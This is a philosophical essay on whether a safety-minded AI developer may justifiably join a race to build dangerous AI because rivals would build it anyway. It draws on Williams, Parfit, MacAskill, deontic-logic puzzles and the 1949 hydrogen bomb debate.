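A utilitarian would tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams doubted that George should take the job. He thought that Jim probably should shoot, but he objected to how utilitarians reach that conclusion. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) quotes Williams's remark that the answer "is not to be found out just by asking the utilitarian's questions".

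Those questions are only about which outcome is better. On the utilitarian view, Jim is as responsible for the deaths he fails to prevent as for the one he causes, so he only has to compare twenty deaths with one. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. If Jim refuses, the captain kills the captives, and it is misleading to describe this as something Jim does to them through the captain. Williams also thought that a person could not treat his deepest commitments as one more item in the total, and abandon them whenever other people's plans changed it. He called requiring this an attack on the person's integrity.

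A developer that joins a race resembles George more than Jim. Jim's single shot saves nineteen people who would certainly have died. George would spend years helping the laboratory succeed, while slowing its research by an amount nobody can measure. The developer goes further than George because it hopes to do the work better than anyone else, whereas George could at least work slowly.

The developer also prevents a much smaller share of the harm than Jim does. In the simple example, joining removes 15% of the risk, and the careful developer causes some of what remains. To match those proportions, the captain would have to propose that Jim shoot three captives, the soldiers shoot fourteen, and the last three go free. If nobody knows which three will be freed, each captive's chance of survival rises from zero to 15%, and all twenty might still beg Jim to accept. But someone who is sure that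 Jim should shoot one person to save nineteen could reasonably be less sure that he should accept this offer.

### Harm that people do together

Butterflies and Wheels offers a simpler case in which replacement does not seem to excuse the act. Some young men come across an old man, and one of them is determined that somebody should rob him. If one of his friends does it instead, the friend plainly bears some blame, even though the old man would have lost his money anyway. The essay concludes that people are no less responsible for what they do because others would have done it.

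Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse more carefully in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people. Each bandit eats one villager's lunch, clearly harming that villager. Every lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans, and the next week the bandits, troubled by conscience, each take one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before.

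Glover argued that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He limited this to harms that come in degrees. The pressure in an AI race is such a harm, because each new competitor may shorten everyone's testing by a few days. So a company cannot excuse its share by saying that nobody would notice it. A catastrophe that one system causes cannot be divided this way.

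Glover had more sympathy for the excuse that someone else will do it. If someone else is certain to act, a refusal can improve the outcome only through side effects, such as the example it sets. Glover took these side effects seriously, but he resisted the absolute rule, which he quoted from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world so long as it does not come "through me".

In the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to judge acts one at a time. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If we looked only at the effects of each act, we would have to conclude that neither gunman harmed him, because the other's bullet would have killed him anyway. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody on its own can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm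 people.

This is a good reply to a developer that claims only to make no difference, especially since AI companies, like the gunmen, act at the same time. (George's rival, by contrast, never enters the laboratory if George takes the job.) But the careful developer claims to make things better, and two more of Parfit's cases are closer to that claim. In both, a poisoner has tricked a man into drinking something that will kill him painfully within minutes.

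In one version, a second person kills the poisoned man painlessly before the poison takes effect, and would have killed him even without the poison. The killer spares him pain, but Parfit still held that the poisoner and the killer together harm him, since he would have lived if both had acted differently. In the other version, the second person can save somebody else's life only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. The second person does so only because the man is about to die anyway, and Parfit thought this was the right thing to do. Parfit defined the people who together harm someone as the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here that group is the poisoner alone, because without the poison the second person would not have killed the man.

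A developer therefore has a much better defence if it would stop building once its rivals did. If it would carry on, it is like the killer who would have struck even without the poison, and doing less harm than its rivals would have done does not excuse it. Anthropic is closer to the first case if it means what it has said about slowing down alongside its rivals.

Parfit's definition is less helpful when everybody makes that promise. Suppose three developers would each stop if, and only if, both of the others did. Any two could end the race by stopping, so there are three smallest groups, and each developer belongs to two of them. It would be strange to clear all three of wrongdoing because each was waiting for the others.

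### MacAskill's two conditions

MacAskill gives the fullest defence of taking a harmful job that someone else would otherwise take. He discusses whether an altruistic graduate should consider working for an oil company or an arms maker to give most of the salary to charity. He asks which choice is "ethically preferable", meaning which one a person has most altruistic reason to make. He says he is not asking what anyone is obliged to do, so his conclusions bear only indirectly on whether taking such a job is permissible.

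He accepts that one may not normally harm some people to help others, even if the total benefit is greater than the harm. For example, a surgeon may not kill a patient to give her organs to five others. But he thinks the objection fails if either of two conditions is met.

One argument is that everyone the job supposedly harms is better off than they would be under the replacement. MacAskill imagines Sophie becoming an engineer at a petrochemical company. Someone else would have taken the job and emitted at least as much carbon dioxide, so nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people she helps with her donations are better off. He argues that if the world's poorest people understood the choice, all of them would ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, who makes nobody worse off by shooting a man the captain would have shot anyway.

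The other condition applies when different people suffer. A wheat speculator may hurt some poor families whom another speculator would not have hurt. MacAskill thinks the trade can still be preferable if she doesn't intend the harm and the benefits outweigh it. If she does less damage than her replacement would have, he compares her to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage, he compares her to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die. The benefit must then be much larger than the harm, because it seems wrong to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other civilians.

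MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories that made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army. Schindler used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. Nearly everyone admires him for it. MacAskill challenges people who object to harmful jobs because of the harm they do to explain why Schindler acted well.

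Even if Schindler acted well, a frontier developer may not resemble him. Schindler reduced the harm from his factories by making weapons badly. In the risk formula, a careful developer reduces the harm by coming first or by influencing its rivals, and to come first it has to be extremely good at building the technology it fears. The people Schindler saved were also out of their captors' reach, whereas everyone is still in danger when the risk falls to 25.5%.

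MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man, a child trafficker or a concentration camp guard, whatever the salary would pay for, partly because the moral reasons against these jobs are much stronger than those against working for an oil company. He doesn't say whether he would also exclude building a technology that might kill everyone. Unlike hit men, its builders don't intend to kill anyone, but they could do far more harm than an oil engineer does.

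### Who gains when the risk falls

The careful developer seems at first to meet MacAskill's first condition easily. A catastrophe that killed everybody would kill the same people whichever company caused it, so if joining lowers the risk, each of them has a better chance of surviving.

But MacAskill's argument about Sophie was stronger, because her supposed victims had some chance of being better off and no risk of being worse off. The developer can rarely promise this, since its system might fail where a rival's would have worked. Suppose the two systems' failures are independent. The careful developer has a 4.5% chance of coming first and causing a catastrophe. In 70% of those cases the rival it beat would have succeeded safely, so joining creates a 3.15% chance that everyone dies when they would otherwise have lived. It also creates a 7.65% chance that everyone lives when they would otherwise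 have died. The difference is the 4.5-point improvement in the chance of survival.

A developer that copied its rivals' design and only added precautions might avoid the 3.15%, since its system would fail only where theirs would have failed too. A developer that took a different technical route could not avoid it. Most people would probably accept the exchange for themselves, as patients accept an operation that is safer on average than another but has dangers of its own. The company would still be gambling on their behalf, and whether it may do so without their consent is a separate question.

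Joining can also harm particular people if it brings the technology forward. Suppose the technology would arrive in five years without the careful developer and in two years with it. A 90-year-old woman who can expect to live three more years would have faced no risk from the technology, but now faces a risk of 25.5%, although her grandchildren are safer. The developer can't justify this risk to her by saying that someone else would have built the technology anyway, because they wouldn't have built it in her lifetime. She might also live to enjoy its benefits, such as better medicine, which would otherwise have come too late for her.

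Smaller harms also shift from some people to others. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud, and some of the victims might not have been defrauded by someone using another company's model. In these cases the developer has to rely on MacAskill's second condition. Because it doesn't intend the fraud, whether its act is permissible depends on whether the benefit is large enough. The comparison with the trolley fits if the developer's product replaces a rival's and does less damage. But a product that adds to what rivals already offer creates a new threat, like the pilot's bombs, and needs a much larger benefit to outweigh the harm.

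So a developer whose technology endangers everybody meets the first condition only on average, and only if its entering the field doesn't make the danger arrive sooner. Its case is therefore stronger than that of the surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save others, but weaker than Sophie's.

### George's integrity

Williams's objection about integrity would remain even if every potential victim gained. MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but thinks that most people who take controversial jobs are not like George. Some, especially the young, have no deep commitment against the work, often because they are still working out what their commitments are. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. Someone who hates oil companies because she cares about the climate may find that working for one and donating her salary serves the climate better. Integrity would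 then require her to revise her attitude to oil companies.

MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated capitalism but worked for years in his family's textile business to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

The Engels example is persuasive because Engels wanted capitalism to end and did not care who ran one cotton firm in the meantime. The argument about mistakes is weaker, because it assumes that an objection to making something is always an objection to its effects. George may care about how many chemical weapons exist and also be committed to never making them. If so, showing him that his work would slow the programme reveals a conflict between two of his commitments rather than a mistake, and Williams denied that adding up consequences could settle such a conflict.

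For AI, the integrity objection therefore applies only to some people. An engineer who believes that nobody should build superintelligence, but takes a job building it because a rival would hire someone worse, is in George's position. Many people at careful companies believe instead that someone should build it well, and they can do the work without betraying that belief. Even where the objection applies, it concerns the engineer's integrity, which a bystander who might die in the catastrophe has little reason to care about.

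### Lesser evils

The developer could concede that imposing a risk of death on everyone is normally wrong but defend it as a lesser evil, acceptable because every available alternative is worse. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, study such acts from the viewpoint of deontologists, who hold that duties can forbid an act even if it would have the best outcome.

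Most deontologists think one ought not to breach a duty even to prevent two other people from breaching the same duty. On that view, one may not murder someone to stop two strangers from each committing a murder. A developer that imposes a risk on people so that others do not impose a larger one is therefore doing something deontologists forbid by default, and a slightly lower total risk is not enough to justify it.

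Philosophers disagree about how much more. Many deontologists would allow someone to divert a trolley towards one person to save five, but Lazar and Graham think it is probably wrong to divert it towards two people to save five. In the simple example, by coming first 30% of the time, the careful developer removes 9 percentage points of its rivals' risk and adds 4.5 of its own. That ratio of two to one is worse than the five to two that Lazar and Graham would probably reject. To reach five to one, the developer's system would need a risk of 6%, compared with 30% for its rivals' systems.

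This comparison is too harsh in one respect. The person on the side track dies to save five others, whereas the developer also protects most of the people it endangers. A smaller margin may be enough when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, and any margin is enough for a patient choosing between two operations. The strict ratio matters more for people like the 90-year-old woman, who bear the risk without getting any of the protection.

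Lazar and Graham's main claim, which they defend tentatively, is that lesser evils are often permissible but not required. On their view, you may divert the trolley to save five people, but you do nothing wrong if you leave it alone. It is harder to show that an act is required than that it is permissible, because one must show not only that there are good enough reasons for it but also that all the alternatives are wrong. Requiring someone to inflict a harm also endorses that harm more strongly than permitting it does, and people who have done nothing to deserve a harm have some claim against such endorsement. Helen Frowe agrees that some lesser evils are optional but thinks that people are required to turn the trolley in the usual case.

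If Lazar and Graham are right, a careful developer that could lower the risk by joining is also permitted to stay out. This contradicts a common view among people who use the relative-safety argument, that anyone who could build the technology more safely has a responsibility to do so. An engineer who declined a job at the most careful company because she did not want to impose this risk on anybody would do nothing wrong, even if a worse engineer took her place.

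Lazar and Graham also describe a case that bears on how a developer must behave if it does join. A trolley is heading for six people. You can do nothing, divert it early and save all six but kill one person on a side track, or divert it late and save only five but kill the same person. They think you may do nothing or divert it early, but may not divert it late. Yet diverting it late would be permissible if it were your only alternative to doing nothing.

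A developer in this position should be judged against the safest way it could join, measured by the effect on the overall risk. It can't justify its conduct by comparing it only with its rivals' conduct or with abstaining. Suppose it could join in a way that lowers the overall risk to 24%, but instead joins in a cheaper way that lowers it to 25.5%. It has made everyone safer than if it had abstained, but it has acted wrongly because it endangered people when it could have protected them better.

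Their view is more favorable to the developer when the outcome is uncertain. If you don't know which lever diverts the trolley early and which diverts it late, they think you may still pull the one that is more likely to be right. The more lives you might save, the greater the risk they think you may take of doing the wrong thing. A developer therefore doesn't need to be certain that joining will help. But even when a lesser evil is justified, the person who caused it morally owes an apology or compensation to the people harmed, and after human extinction nobody would be left to receive it.

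### Asking a gentler killer to stop

Williams's captives beg Jim to shoot. But a participant in an online argument about Anthropic said they would ask someone who was killing them and their friends to stop, even if the killer's justification was that it was better to do it themselves than leave it to somebody else. The participant would also ask a company to stop building something likely to kill them.

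Another participant compared this to facing a firing squad and pleading with only one of the soldiers. The comparison has some force, since one soldier's refusal would not save the prisoner. But the prisoner can plead with all of them, and a soldier's prediction that the others will fire does not by itself justify his firing.

A better reply from a defender of plans like Anthropic's was that if a would-be murderer holds back, the victim normally lives, whereas if a careful developer holds back, someone else may build the technology and everyone may die anyway. The critic answered that if several people are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong to try to murder him yourself in a way slightly less likely to succeed. The defender thought a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient was a closer comparison, because neither the surgeon nor the developer wants anyone to die.

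The defender is right that intention matters here. Someone who joins the plot against Bob intends to kill him, whereas an AI company does not intend to kill anyone. But the comparison to a surgeon is also imperfect because, as the critic pointed out, surgeons ask their patients first.

The defender also appealed to war, arguing that it was just for Allied soldiers to kill German soldiers, many of whom were conscripts with little choice. Similarly, the defender argued, a country that thinks nuclear weapons are terrible should not give up its own while hostile countries keep theirs, and the uranium miners who supply it are part of the same enterprise. The defender concluded that ordinary prohibitions have exceptions when others are already doing something terrible, and proposed another exception. If the disaster may well happen anyway, one may take steps that make it less likely overall, even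 if they also add some risk.

One reply was that the German soldiers had lost their moral protection against being killed by fighting for the Nazis, while most people whom AI endangers have done nothing comparable and are not even customers of the companies. This distinguishes AI work from killing enemy soldiers but not from making nuclear weapons, because a nuclear deterrent threatens millions of civilians. Anyone who accepts such a deterrent accepts putting innocent people at risk to reduce a larger danger.

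Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, offers a stronger reason to treat AI differently from nuclear weapons. A country wants nuclear weapons to keep a nuclear-armed enemy from destroying it, and once both have them, neither wants to use them. AI companies, however, have an economic incentive to keep going further than one another. The difference matters most for accidents. A country's nuclear weapons can deter an enemy from using its own, but deterrence does not stop a careless company from losing control of its AI, even if a careful company has AI too. The analogy with wartime weapons therefore better supports a developer that fears an enemy's deliberate use of AI than one that fears a rival's mistake.

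Some critics would allow no such exceptions. Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, writes in his profile on the site that it is wrong to "directly cause the end of the world", even for someone fatalistic about what will happen. In the online argument, the critic defended a firm rule by saying that people are bad at predicting the consequences of crossing moral lines and good at finding reasons to cross them. The defender answered that people developed such rules for ordinary life, and that nobody has tested them on technologies that might end ordinary life.

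If we assume that the developer has the facts right and really is lowering the risk, the critic's reason for the rule no longer applies, because the developer hasn't miscalculated. It would then be hard to tell people that they should accept a higher chance of death so that one company can avoid building something dangerous itself. But an actual developer has only its own estimate, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to expect the estimates of those who go ahead to be too favourable. The rule is therefore considerably stronger in practice than in the philosopher's example.

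### What profit changes

Jim gains nothing by shooting, but George would get a salary that his family badly needs. A utilitarian counts that salary as one more reason for him to take the job. If a careful developer lowers the risk by joining, it does so whether or not its founders profit.

Profit affects what the developer can justify. If one of the young men takes over the robbery so that he can steal half of the old man's money instead of all of it, the old man is better off than he would have been. His friend's threat explains why the robber took the money, but he has no excuse for keeping it, because he could give it back. This objection doesn't apply to Schindler, who spent his fortune on the people he was protecting.

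A company that says it builds only to lower the risk can similarly justify the revenue it needs to do that, for example to pay for frontier research. The relative-safety argument doesn't justify keeping more than that. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares answers much of the charge that they are building AI for the money. It doesn't remove the financial pressure entirely, because someone who plans to give away billions still has a reason to want the shares to be worth more.

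Deontologists also limit how much an agent's own losses can count. As Lazar and Graham explain, people can be required to accept greater losses to avoid harming others than to help them, and harming someone deliberately for one's own benefit is especially hard to justify. A developer therefore can't refuse a precaution merely because it is expensive. It may refuse one that would make it lose the lead and so raise the overall risk, but it then has both a commercial and a safety reason to refuse, and outsiders, and perhaps insiders, will find it hard to tell which one motivated the company.

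Profit therefore also matters when deciding who should judge the facts. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post by someone taking a job there, asked why the writer was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The commenter thought that people who assess the safety of Anthropic's models should not stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that further training is unsafe. MacAskill has a similar worry about the philanthropists he discusses, who may come to share their rich colleagues' values and keep the money. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. But such a deed would not make a company's estimate of its rivals' recklessness more accurate, and the whole defence depends on that estimate.

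## Why ranking developers does not settle whether anyone should build

Suppose a careful developer is justified in joining a race that will go on without it. It doesn't follow that there should be a race. We can use a ranking of developers to decide who should build the technology if somebody does, but not whether anyone should build it at all. People easily confuse these two questions because the answers to both use the word "should". A puzzle from the logic of obligation helps to locate the mistake.

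### The gentle murder paradox

James Forrester published the puzzle in his 1984 paper "Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan". The puzzle starts from three statements that can all be true.

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.

The second and third statements seem to imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. But he can't murder Jones gently without murdering him, so it seems that Smith ought to murder Jones. That contradicts the first statement. It would also mean that Smith may murder Jones, since people may do whatever they ought to do.

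The reasoning first drops the condition, moving from "if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently" to "Smith ought to murder Jones gently". It then concludes that Smith ought to murder Jones. Forrester blamed the second step. Many other philosophers blame the first, because they read the conditional statement as ranking the gentle murder least bad among the outcomes in which Smith murders Jones. That ranking leaves out every outcome in which Jones lives, so it doesn't settle whether Smith may kill him.

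The inference from "this developer is the safest" to "somebody should build the technology" has the same form. Its premises are that the safest developer should build the technology if anyone does, and that somebody will. Its conclusion is that the safest developer should build it, and therefore that somebody should. The first premise depends only on how the developers' risks compare. Those risks were 15% and 30% in the earlier example, but the premise would be just as true if they were 85% and 90%. It leaves out the outcome in which nobody builds the technology and it poses no risk.

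Unlike Smith, who can choose not to murder Jones, a developer may be unable to stop its rivals from building. Patricia Greenspan argued in 1975 that when an obligation depends on a condition, we may conclude that the obligation applies once the condition holds and the person can no longer change that. If you miss the train, you ought to phone your host, but while you can still catch it, you ought to run. On her view, a lone developer whose rivals will build regardless of what it does may sometimes conclude that it should build too.

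Even if a developer is safer than its rivals, it doesn't follow that somebody should build the technology. A surgeon ought to treat a man who has been stabbed, and she can do so only if somebody has stabbed him, but that doesn't mean the stabbing ought to have happened. She is making the best of something others should not have done, and a careful developer can claim at most to be doing the same.

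### How the answer depends on who is asking

Greenspan's condition gives different results for people who control different things. In the earlier example of ten companies that plan to mine above a town's water supply, each company can reasonably take the other nine's plans as given. The town council cannot take any of the plans as given, because no company may dig without its approval. If the councillors approved the safest applicant on the ground that somebody was going to mine there anyway, they would be treating their own decision as already made.

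| Who is asking | What they may take as given | What they are deciding |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Rivals' plans, unless it can change them | Whether it builds |
| The leading companies together | The plans of companies outside the group | Whether any of them builds |
| A national government | Developers abroad, unless diplomacy can reach them | Whether anyone in its territory builds |
| A treaty conference | States that refuse to join | Whether anyone in the member states builds |

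As the group grows, less of the replacement lies outside its control, and none does once every capable developer belongs to it.

A company deciding whether to build may cite its rivals' plans as a reason to go ahead. But if its executives testify to a legislature about a ban that would bind those rivals too, "they will build it anyway" is a poor objection, since the ban is meant to change what the rivals do. The executives could still object that the ban would be unenforceable or that developers abroad would ignore it. Legislators can ask for evidence of these claims about the ban.

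### Professor Procrastinate

People sometimes treat even their own future conduct as given. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter give an example in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone else will write a review, though not as good as the one he could have written.

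Jackson and Pargetter thought the lazy reviewer ought to decline the review, because declining is better than accepting and then not writing it, which is what he would actually do. Other philosophers reply that he ought to accept, because he is able to accept and write the review, and laziness shouldn't release him from a duty. The two sides agree on more than it seems, since Jackson and Pargetter also held that he ought to accept and write the review. His laziness gives the editor a reason to ask someone else, but it doesn't excuse him, because he could overcome it.

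Suppose a government's ministers say that they could ban a technology but would never enforce the ban, so they had better let the safest company build it. They are in the professor's position. If their forecast is right, they may have picked the best outcome they will actually allow. But they have still failed to do what they should, and they can't blame the developers for their own failure to enforce a ban.

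The example also applies to a careful developer, which, like the professor, may be the best qualified to do the job. Suppose it plans to join the race, take the lead, and pause before the most dangerous step. If it would in fact keep going, then on Jackson and Pargetter's view it should not join, however good the complete plan would have been. Its ability to pause is no defense, because the professor was also able to write.

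### What happens if every developer uses the argument

Any developer that believes itself the safest can use the relative-safety argument, and several can believe it at once. Suppose three companies each put their own risk at 15% and the others' at 30%, when the true figure for all three is 25%. Each builds because it expects the other two to build, and their forecasts come true because all three made the same one. Together they create a 25% risk that would not exist if all three had stayed out.

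Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, raise this objection in a different setting. They imagine that in 2080 a company called OpenMind creates Emma, a detailed and probably conscious computer emulation of a human brain. To make her safe and useful, the company confines her, deceives her and reshapes her values. OpenMind might argue that if it took the time to treat her well, less ethical rivals would capture the market and treat such minds far worse.

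The two philosophers call this defence "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acted on it, they would strengthen the competition that each feared, whereas much of the reason for fear would disappear if they all ignored it and treated their emulations decently. They add that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special burden not to intensify the race. This also applies to frontier developers, since a company in the lead can hardly say that it is only keeping up.

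Bradley and Saad write that this feature "may not decisively show" that the defence is unacceptable, because the ethics of technological races is hard. They are right to be cautious. Plenty of innocent choices, such as becoming a dentist, would be disastrous if everyone made them. And if a company holds back because it would be good if everyone did, that does not make the others hold back.

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) illustrates this problem with two people who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each can truthfully say that pushing would have made things worse, given what the other did, even though they would have gained four points if both had pushed. If pushing stands for holding back from a dangerous technology, two developers can each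 be right that building is better given what the other is doing, even though it would be better if neither built.

Regan's remedy was for people to find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for those who are. This requires more than following the ideal rule regardless of what others do, or just reacting to what they do. Developers could all adopt a similar policy without creating a race. Each would build only while others are building, tell them so, and make serious efforts to learn whether they would stop. Anthropic's statement that it expects to slow down if others verifiably do the same covers part of this policy. The policy also requires a developer to ask its rivals whether they would stop before relying on their refusal.

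### The hydrogen bomb

In the winter of 1949 American officials had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. Many of them thought nobody should have such a weapon. President Harry Truman had announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller and others wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the Super.

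The General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the meeting. The members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They saw no limit to its power, since a designer could always add more fuel. All eight who attended agreed that it would be wrong to commit the country to an all-out effort. In the same report they asked for faster work on battlefield atomic weapons and on ways to produce more material for bombs, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

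The advisers disagreed about how firm the refusal to build the hydrogen bomb should be. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide. The six answered the objection that the Russians might succeed in building one by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying. They added that if the Soviet Union ever used the weapon, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reprisal. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

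Much of this reply would hold even if the Soviet Union had been certain to build the bomb. The majority doubted that it would do so within ten years, but they mainly argued that the United States would lose little by not having one too, so a Soviet bomb would not oblige it to build its own.

The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, used even harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they would have made the American commitment depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the president call the programme wrong on ethical grounds and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. Inspectors would not be essential, because outsiders could probably detect a test, and the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs if another country cheated. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) records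 Fermi's later testimony that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

The majority's "never" may also have been less absolute than it looked. In the 1954 hearings on his security clearance, excerpted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said the members had told the Commission that theirs could not be "an unqualified and permanent opposition". He was defending himself when he said this, and he conceded that the annex he had signed contained the word "never".

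*Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) gave Truman a divided recommendation from Lilienthal, the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman, and his four colleagues. Three opposed development. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean feared that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Russians a potential monopoly. All five accepted that American and Soviet programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way". Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, also argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

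#### Truman's decision

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and that American abstention would not stop others from developing it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why American restraint would lead Stalin to hold back, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor his ally James Conant ever gave solid reasons for thinking it would.

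On 31 January 1950 Truman met Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary for seven minutes to discuss the hydrogen bomb. According to Acheson's assistant, who was probably repeating what Acheson told him, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case they had no choice.

Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, which left open whether they would build it if the United States proposed that neither country should. Like a single company facing its rivals, he could not command the Soviet laboratories. But he could negotiate with their government, so he could also ask the absolute question on behalf of both countries. In his announcement, published by the Truman Library as *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is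 achieved". He made no proposal to the Soviet Union about this weapon before ordering the work.

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly from the options his advisers gave him, but that they gave him too few. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests. It had detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory and could have checked compliance the same way. Nobody could be sure of having a working hydrogen bomb without testing one, so a test ban would have come close to banning the weapon. It would also have left both sides free to continue theoretical work, which would have limited the harm to either side if the other cheated.

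Bundy exaggerates slightly when he says that nobody presented a different choice to the president. The commissioners' memorandum gave a few lines each to the conditional pledge and the secret approach that Dean and Strauss wanted, but no official turned either into a plan that Truman could have adopted. Bundy's complaint is that two governments made so large a decision and neither asked the other whether there was an alternative. He does not claim that Stalin would have accepted a test ban.

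Some officials hoped to start with a smaller step, a programme to find out whether the bomb was feasible. The advice that Truman approved, part of which survives in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether such a programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". It did, because the scientists had warned that only a full test would settle feasibility, and by then the weapon would exist. Acheson had removed a paragraph from the recommendation explicitly deferring the decision on development. In March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. Like the professor, officials who approve a first step because they can refuse the next one should ask whether they actually would refuse it.

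#### What the rivals were doing

The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons. In August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a much smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion. It tested a true hydrogen bomb, with a yield of a few megatons, in November 1955.

Soviet records support Truman's advisers on one point. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, dates the official Soviet effort to June 1948, about 16 months before Oppenheimer's committee met, so the Russians would already have been at work if the United States had refused to build the bomb in 1950. But Goncharov also traces the start of that effort to intelligence about American research. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of American work on the Super, and Soviet leaders took it as evidence that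 the United States might be about to make major advances. They demanded drastic measures to catch up, although the Americans were giving the project low priority at the time. Each government was responding to a rival programme that it had partly imagined, and its response made the other's fears more accurate.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York tried to compare what the United States risked by building the hydrogen bomb with what it would have risked by refusing. He assumed that the Russians would have ignored American restraint. In the worst case he thought plausible, they would still have tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Americans would have started their own crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, with better computers and more data than in 1950, and would have had a comparable bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In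 the meantime they would have had many more atomic bombs than the Russians, some yielding half a megaton.

York thought the Russians would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because they would not have learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed. He also saw a small chance, much less than even, that the delay would have allowed Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree not to build the weapon.

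These dates are York's estimates of events that never happened, and he was a committed supporter of test bans. But his worst case does not depend on Soviet goodwill and has no obvious disaster in it. If he is right, the United States could have waited, offered a ban, and still responded in time if the offer failed, so the forecast that the Russians would build the bomb did not justify the decision, even though it was true. Bundy accepts the technical case but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage of an apparent Soviet breakthrough. That risk may explain why Truman didn't wait. Like the professor's laziness, it is a weaker justification, because American politicians and voters would have imposed the penalty themselves.

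### When a comparison does reach the absolute question

Ranking developers by safety does not normally settle whether anyone should build, because it is also possible that nobody builds. A comparison of risks can settle that question if having nobody build is impossible or more dangerous than building. This can happen in three ways.

#### No available coordination could prevent building

If no law, agreement or joint refusal could stop the technology, the only remaining question is who builds it. A company can't show that the technology is unstoppable by showing that it couldn't stop it alone, because a group acting together might be able to.

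Franklin Roosevelt had reason to think he faced such a case in 1941, when he gave high priority to building an atomic bomb. Nobody could have negotiated a reliable nuclear treaty with Hitler, and a German bomb would have been far worse than an American one. But the fear that Germany would build one was mistaken, as Bundy notes. Evidence that talks would fail is therefore not enough to justify building without evidence that the technology is inevitable, which the first premise requires. The condition can also lapse, as it did when Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed this reason for the bomb two months before the first test.

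#### Building is itself the defence

A dangerous technology can protect people from a threat that would exist even if nobody else built the technology. In the late 1940s, many Americans thought their atomic bombs made up for the much larger armies that the Soviet Union and its allies could raise. On that view, Western Europe would have been open to invasion in a world without atomic bombs, so the United States was justified in having them even if no rival did.

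Dean made a similar case for the hydrogen bomb. He suggested that the Soviet Union might put off an aggressive war if it knew that a single American weapon could obliterate Moscow. His argument makes the right comparison, between having the weapon and not having it, rather than between American and Soviet builders. But a defence justifies a new danger only to the extent that it adds protection people do not already have, and the factual case for that was weak. Dean and his fellow commissioners had agreed that hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956, compared with continuing to make atomic bombs.

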